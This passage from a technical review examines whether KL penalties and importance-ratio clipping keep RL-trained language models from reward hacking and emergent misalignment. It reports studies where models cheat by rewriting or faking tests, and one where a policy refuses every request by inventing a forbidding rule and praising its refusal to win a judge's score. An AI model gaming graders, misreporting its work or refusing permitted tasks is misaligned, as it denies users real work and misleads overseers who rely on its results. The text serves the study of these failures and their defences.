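They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations (about e⁻¹⁰) has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. They therefore estimate that the agent's KL divergence from the human text that trained Mixtral is more than 10 nats, even though its divergence from Mixtral is within 10 nats. This estimate is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations in the training data.

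The results come from three runs with 20 nats and three with 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that earned much less reward. They also acknowledge that maximizing reward is not what makes silence simple. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior with little KL, but it doesn't test whether near-maximal reward usually comes from simple behavior.

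### Later tests with flawed rewards

More recent experiments test KL penalties against flawed rewards, but they do not fix a KL budget or test the theorem directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge, then evaluated it with the larger model gpt-oss-120b. Every run, whether it used no penalty or a β between 0.001 and 0.1, ended in similar reward hacking and scored poorly with the larger model.

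In another of their runs, with a judge that reasons before scoring and no KL penalty, the Llama policy found one template for all kinds of requests. It refused, invented a rule that forbade the request, and praised its own refusal. The larger model gave these responses high scores. Simple behavior earned high reward here, which fits the premise about simplicity, but one case can't establish a general tendency.

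Two other papers found that a KL penalty can help. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks exploited its grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploitation, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so the penalty evidently prevented most of the useful learning too. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary learned reward, but that the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to be cautious.

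The size of the grader's worst errors may matter. An agent that makes the test edit 1% of the time has a KL of 0.08 nats from the reference model, but if a faulty grader gave the edit a reward of 10,000, the agent's average reward would rise by 100. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors aren't very rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small KL without being any more useful than the reference model.

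Kwa and colleagues also prove that optimizing with a KL penalty increases usefulness if errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's real usefulness. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Using their best adversarial text in 1% of responses would have required 13.35 nats of KL and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A pass-or-fail grader can't give enormous rewards either, so this particular failure doesn't threaten the coding agent. But they note that independence is doubtful in practice, and the test edit requires little KL even when the reward never exceeds 1.

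### How far the argument reaches

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a real network may assign an action a lower probability than an ideal Bayesian predictor would. Cohen and colleagues reply that failures of ideal prediction should make developers wary as real predictors become more careful and open-minded. Their argument justifies concern, but it doesn't establish how probable a given action is under a given model.

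The theorem also proves only that a high-reward policy with a small total KL exists, and training still has to find it. In the Mixtral experiment, the researchers built an environment in which silence was easy to find and well rewarded, and the agent learned entirely from its own samples. Neither the theorem nor the experiment involves off-policy data. Off-policy traces of the behavior would make the search unnecessary, but the change in policy would require the same KL.

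The recent training recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo omit the KL penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Cohen and colleagues' statement that all leading language models were kept close to a purely predictive reference model is therefore out of date.

### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability any of those hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

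Suppose two hypotheses about the programmers are equally plausible.

| | Repair A | Repair B | Test edit | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.6 | 0.3995 | 0.0005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

An agent can always make the edit with a KL divergence of 7.6 nats from the Bayesian average, but the same edit has infinite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator. As long as the set of plausible hypotheses includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates do. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues show that the set includes the true hypothesis with high probability if the plausibility threshold is low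 enough.

This guarantee makes the imitator ask for help even with harmless choices. In the example, it asks 20% of the time, almost entirely because the hypotheses differ about two honest repairs. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare, but the decline could be slow. A request probability that falls as t^(−0.4) meets the condition and would still produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

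Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but they don't endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is strong reason to think it covers every relevant hypothesis. They also expect the method to limit superhuman performance, because it blocks radically unfamiliar good actions along with bad ones. The method protects only against actions the demonstrators never take. If the training data includes programmers who edit tests to make them pass, the imitator can learn to permit such edits.

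### A reference model that is too confident

A reference model can also fail by giving too many actions almost no probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied simulated robots trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy fitted to expert demonstrations. For each state, the reference policy predicted an average action and a variance around it. The policy was most confident away from the demonstrations, where it had the least evidence, because its variance shrank toward zero there.

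For these policies, the KL penalty includes the squared distance between their average actions, divided by twice the reference policy's variance. At a distance of 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 125 nats when it is 0.001. When the researchers reduced the reference policy's variance but kept its average actions fixed, the penalty and its gradients grew very large, and learning slowed or collapsed.

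A Gaussian process solved the problem because its variance grows with distance from the demonstrations. Setting a minimum variance or using an ensemble of networks did not. On a task in which a robot hand had to open a door, all the reference policies had the same average actions and differed only in how they estimated variance. The Gaussian process led to nearly 100% success, compared with at most 20% for the neural-network methods. But it took longer to compute, and with 15,000 data points, a training epoch on one locomotion task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

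Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens and have no variance to collapse, so the explosion wouldn't occur in the same form. But a reference model fitted to a narrow set of repairs could still give every unfamiliar action a tiny probability. If that probability were one in a trillion, the penalty would be 27.6 nats for the test edit and for an equally unfamiliar honest repair. This would accidentally strengthen the protection against the edit, but it would also keep the agent from learning some useful repairs.

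## Experiments on whether restrained behavior survives training

Supervised fine-tuning has no importance ratio to clip, so of the limits discussed so far, only a KL penalty can restrain it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) tested such a penalty against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

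### A KL penalty during harmful fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on four datasets, one of code with hidden security flaws and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples. They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions (eight in three formats each), and GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

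The penalty measured the KL divergence between the trained and original models' next-token probabilities at each token of the training examples. Computing it from both models' logits avoided the problems of estimators such as K3. The loss was the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus 0.1 times this divergence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from the 7-billion-parameter model on the general questions and on new questions from the field it was trained on.

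| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty reduced general misalignment by 90% to 92%, even though it never applied to a general question. It reduced misalignment in the trained field by only 31% to 62%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training on the three advice datasets produced general misalignment of 35% to 41% without the penalty and 2.5% to 5.8% with it.

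A larger weight suppressed both kinds of misalignment. On the medical data, raising the weight from 0.03 to 0.3 reduced general misalignment from 10.3% to zero and medical misalignment from 52.5% to 6.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper gives both 2.2% and 3.0% for the legal data at a weight of 0.1, so small differences are unreliable.

These runs were also short, at about 340 updates each, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty prevents general misalignment or only delays it. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) that the misalignment generalizes after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the parameters than misalignment confined to one field, and is also more stable. If so, the penalty keeps the model away from a solution that training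 would otherwise find easily, and the protection lasts only while the penalty is applied.

### What else the penalty blocks

To measure how much a KL penalty limits learning, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With a KL weight of 0.1, accuracy did not change. The penalty did not hurt accuracy on a version with the usual meanings.

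The KL penalty also did no harm on reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none of them in the required form. Accuracy reached 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. The results on the two tasks probably differ because OpSwap contradicts the model's confident predictions, whereas a Faroese answer is a phrase the model can copy from the passage. A KL penalty discourages a harmless new meaning for the plus sign as strongly as a harmful new habit if both have the same low probability under the original model.

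The model learned less on OpSwap than the earlier calculation for imitation with a KL penalty suggested. At this penalty weight, the calculation gave a demonstrated one-in-a-million action a probability of about 69%. The OpSwap score may be lower because an answer needs several unfamiliar tokens in a row, or because one pass over the data ended before the model reached the balance between imitation and the penalty.

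In a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. It reached 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3, and fell to 61.3% at β = 1. The researchers didn't measure misalignment in these runs, so all their evidence that the penalty protects restraint comes from supervised training.

### How training on one task changes another

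Emergent misalignment spreads through parameters that different prompts share. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues studied this spread in their small multiplication network. A wrong answer became rarer if the grader accepted it on one problem and more common if the grader accepted it on all 64.

A short calculation explains the two directions. Suppose the grader accepts a particular wrong answer on a share u of the problems, and the model's responses pass at an average rate V. The wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the grader accepts it and −V where the grader rejects it. If the model is equally likely to give this answer on every problem, and all the problems influence one another equally, the average push on it is

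u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely when u, the share of problems on which the grader accepts it, exceeds V, the share the model currently passes. As the model improves, V rises and fewer wrong answers meet this condition. An answer that the grader accepts on every problem has u = 1, so training keeps making it more likely until the model passes every time.

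Problems don't all count equally in real networks, so Li and colleagues weight each problem by the model's probability of giving the wrong answer to it and by how strongly the problems' gradients are related. Along one series of training runs, the weighted formula predicted the direction of the effect between problems in 93% of averaged measurements but only 70% of individual ones. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

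The earlier results came from exact gradients. The effect was much stronger with GRPO, using eight sampled responses per problem. Wrong answers started at about 13% of the accepted responses. Their share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all the problems had the same one. A shared wrong answer became more common once the grader accepted it on more than about 27% of the problems.

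These GRPO runs had no importance ratio, clipping or KL penalty. A separate experiment with exact gradients used a KL penalty of 0.3, which restored the original mix of accepted answers but lowered accuracy.

Every task with exposed tests would likewise make the coding agent more likely to edit the tests. Some repairs to a grader therefore help more than others. Li and colleagues started from a network with both kinds of wrong answer and compared two repairs, each removing 64 accepted errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the answer shared by all the problems and 90.9% when they removed the 64 separate ones. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. By the same reasoning, making the test files read-only could help a coding agent more than fixing an equal number of scattered mistakes in the tests.

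### Seeding a behavior and then rewarding it

The multiplication network had already learned its wrong answers because they made up 3% of its supervised training target. A test edit with a probability of one in a million is too rare for training on the agent's own samples to reinforce it in the same way. Fine-tuning on a small amount of outside data can make the edit common enough to be reinforced.

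Suppose developers fine-tune the agent on a set of traces in which 1% contain the edit, and then use ordinary reinforcement learning on the agent's own samples. Fine-tuning moves the edit's probability toward 1%. At 1%, a batch of 512 responses contains about five edits, whereas the original agent would produce one edit in about 2,000 batches.

The limits on outside data no longer matter, because the agent writes the edits itself and their importance ratios start near 1. In the one-logit model with a learning rate of 1, the edit would need about 108 more steps to reach a probability of one half, compared with a million from its original probability. Clipping at 1.2 would allow the same rise in 22 rounds. If developers save the KL reference model after the fine-tuning stage, the penalty for always making the edit also falls from 13.8 nats to 4.6.

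Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this sequence in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, and returned one file with the solution and another with the test. A model could cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the numbers in the problem. Training rewarded any response that passed its own test. The researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right, but used this check only for measurement.

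The outside data came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every trace that passed its own test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining traces, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating.

Without fine-tuning on these traces, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had both been honest without it, still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised their cheating rates to over 96%, so a test between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could easily have missed the problem.

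Cheating stayed near zero throughout in Llama-3.1-8B, however, and below 20% in two smaller models. When the researchers removed the cheating traces before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other defense they tried. The cheating traces, rather than fine-tuning itself, were therefore responsible for the earlier cheating.

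The proportion of cheating traces seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after training on 15,599 traces, of which about 190 (1.2%) showed cheating. In another experiment, only 100 of 2,000 traces (5%) showed cheating, yet its cheating rate eventually reached about 80%. One would expect this if fine-tuning moves an action's probability toward its share of the data. The larger set also meant more training, so the comparison isn't exact. A cleaner test kept the set at 2,000 traces and varied the share of cheating traces from 5% to 20%. All three small models tested took longest to start cheating when the share was 5%.

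The traces may also determine how a model cheats. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. The models differ in size, so the traces may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, an AI monitor judged what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3% before either training stage to 38% after both. It reached 14% on harder problems from LeetCode.

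### A KL penalty toward a seeded model

*Countdown-Code* lists neither a KL weight nor a clipping bound. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to test whether a KL penalty stops the second stage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on demonstrations, 10% of which cheated, then trained it with GRPO, penalizing divergence from the fine-tuned model with a weight β of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The cheating rate ended above 96% in all three cases.

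The KL weights in this experiment were far too small to restrain cheating. The researchers say the penalty failed because it works on individual tokens, whereas cheating is a property of the whole response. But the token divergences add up over the response, so a large enough weight would restrain it. If the reference model cheats in 10% of responses and nothing else earns reward, the weight β has to exceed about 0.46 to keep cheating below 50%.

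On puzzles that the model can solve, the penalty should preserve the ratio of honest solutions to cheating. If the fine-tuned model solved every puzzle honestly in 20% of attempts and cheated in 10%, cheating would make up a third of the rewarded responses at the optimum. The observed share was much higher. Most of the honest solutions may have come from a few puzzles, or training may have departed from the optimum in the way Li and colleagues describe, since rewriting the test works on every puzzle.

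In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, the same 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat without any seeding, reaching about 60%. The demonstrations in this experiment probably made cheating more frequent, but they may not have been necessary for the model to learn it.

Damani and colleagues' own method did much better. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to estimate whether a response came from the demonstrations or from the model, and multiplied the test reward by that estimate. An ideal discriminator gives a type of response the value

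share in demonstrations / (share in demonstrations + share in model's responses)

If half of the model's rewarded responses cheat, a cheating response gets a reward of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and an honest one gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The reward for cheating falls as cheating becomes more common.

In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then returned to near zero, ending at about 1%. Honest accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a run trained on the true reward. The method relies on mostly honest demonstrations, because a discriminator trained mostly on examples of test editing would push the model toward editing tests.

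### What brings cheating forward

Once a model can sample a behavior, the rest of the training recipe affects how soon the behavior takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but didn't show its code, so the model could cheat by writing its own lenient one. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated.

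A higher initial cheating rate didn't always lead to an earlier onset, so a developer who measures only how often a model cheats before training can misjudge which run is riskier. With the same starting model, onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses sampled per problem.

Cheating appeared earlier when training started with easy problems than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when there are few honest solutions to compete with the cheating ones. This is consistent with the earlier point that an honest repair protects against the test edit only while the agent can find such a repair.

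Sampling more responses per problem could also bring onset forward. The researchers' explanation is that larger groups are more likely to contain a rare cheating response. GRPO's scaling strengthens this effect. If one response in a group of G succeeds and the rest fail, its advantage is √(G − 1), or about 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. For a cheating response with a small probability p, on a problem where nothing else succeeds, the average push per response is then about

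p · √(G − 1)

Sampling four times as many responses roughly doubles this push. Under the plain policy gradient, a larger group would only reduce the noise.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts onset without running the full training. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a cheating response and anything else. It learns from recorded runs how a reward for a response to one problem changes the probabilities for other problems. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs varied widely.

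The researchers used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which reached onset 96.6% later on average than four ordinary ones. This roughly doubles the time before cheating takes over. The delay is useful if the run ends before then, but it doesn't prevent cheating in longer runs. A lower learning rate may have had a larger effect. At 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, the simulator and the five-run estimate both had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to runs that never reach onset, so the zero errors probably mean that cheating never became dominant in these runs.

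The runs used KL weights of 0.001 and 0.01, but *SimHack* doesn't compare onset at the two weights. All the training used the model's own samples, so the results concern what happens after a behavior has become common enough to sample.

### Whether a model's own samples disturb it less

Kaczér and colleagues directly compared the effects of training a model on its own text and on text from another source. They mixed ordinary, harmless conversations into the harmful fine-tuning data, with responses taken either from a public dataset or from the original model's own answers to that dataset's prompts.

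With the 32-billion-parameter model and 5% added data, general misalignment fell from an average of 30% to about 5%, whether the added data used public responses or the model's own. But 7.4% of the model's general responses were incoherent after training with the public responses, compared with 1.8% after training with its own.

This is probably because a model's own unfiltered samples pull it back toward the original model once other data has moved it. At the start of training, the average gradient on these samples is zero, because they already occur as often as the model predicts. The loss on them equals, up to a constant, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reversed divergence from the original model, measured on ordinary prompts.

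The penalty in the main experiment, by contrast, applied to the harmful examples, so it also opposed what the developer was trying to teach. After training on the medical data, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 64.3% of medical questions with neither defense, 62.7% when the mix included its own samples, and 37.7% with the KL penalty. A developer with a legitimate but unusual task would therefore do better to anchor the model on other prompts.

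This kind of anchor puts little direct penalty on making a rare action more likely. If the test edit's probability rose from one in a million to 10%, the reversed divergence in that situation would be about 0.11 nats, compared with 1.06 for the usual KL divergence. Any protection would have to come mostly from parameters the edit shares with ordinary behavior.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own samples, but it selects among them by reward, so the average gradient isn't zero. It can leave unrelated skills intact, as RL-PLUS did even with some outside data, but it doesn't protect habits that reduce reward.

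In a bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and told every model to correct the code without rewriting it from scratch. Fine-tuning on human repairs produced small edits but didn't reliably fix the bugs. Reinforcement learning produced correct programs more often, mostly by rewriting the code. In a separate experiment on fiction, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone after reinforcement learning with an AI judge, compared with about 10% of human stories.

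Khalifa and colleagues' results also suggest that on-policy training is most likely to erode restraint when breaking it earns reward. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B cheated in about 3% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 17% after reinforcement learning on its own samples.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the importance ratio, clipping and the KL penalty on the same outside data while measuring a restrained behavior. The table shows what each one tested.

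| Study | How harmful or cheating examples entered | Limit compared | Behavior measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczér and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | KL weights from 0 to 1 | Harmful answers |
| Li and colleagues | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | KL penalty, with exact gradients | Accepted wrong answers |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | None | Cheating |
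| Damani and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | Cheating |
| Deng and colleagues | The model's own samples only | None reported | Onset of cheating |

When researchers used outside examples of the unwanted behavior, they trained on them with a supervised loss, which has no importance ratio. These studies can approximate a reinforcement learning run that gives outside traces a ratio near 1, as happens when engineers divide by the snapshot policy's probability. They can't show how an agent responds to a trace whose test edit has a weight of 0.000002.

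Azarbal and colleagues came closer in their recontextualization experiments, where they reinforced responses the model had sampled under a different prompt. They compared prompts but did not compare importance-ratio denominators or clipping rules.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same rewarded traces, changing only the importance ratio's denominator, the clipping rule and the KL weight. It would need several updates per batch, or clipping would never take effect, and at least one KL weight large enough to matter. The researchers should compute the edit's probability from the model's logits after every round, because estimating a one-in-a-million rate by sampling would take millions of responses. Training would also have to continue well after the first copy adopted the edit, to show whether the other settings prevent the edit or only delay it.

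Li and colleagues' network would be a convenient place to start because it runs without a graphics processor and gives the exact probability of every answer. The one-logit model predicts a very large difference between training without a ratio and training with exact correction, so even a small experiment should show whether shared parameters or the Adam optimizer remove most of that difference.
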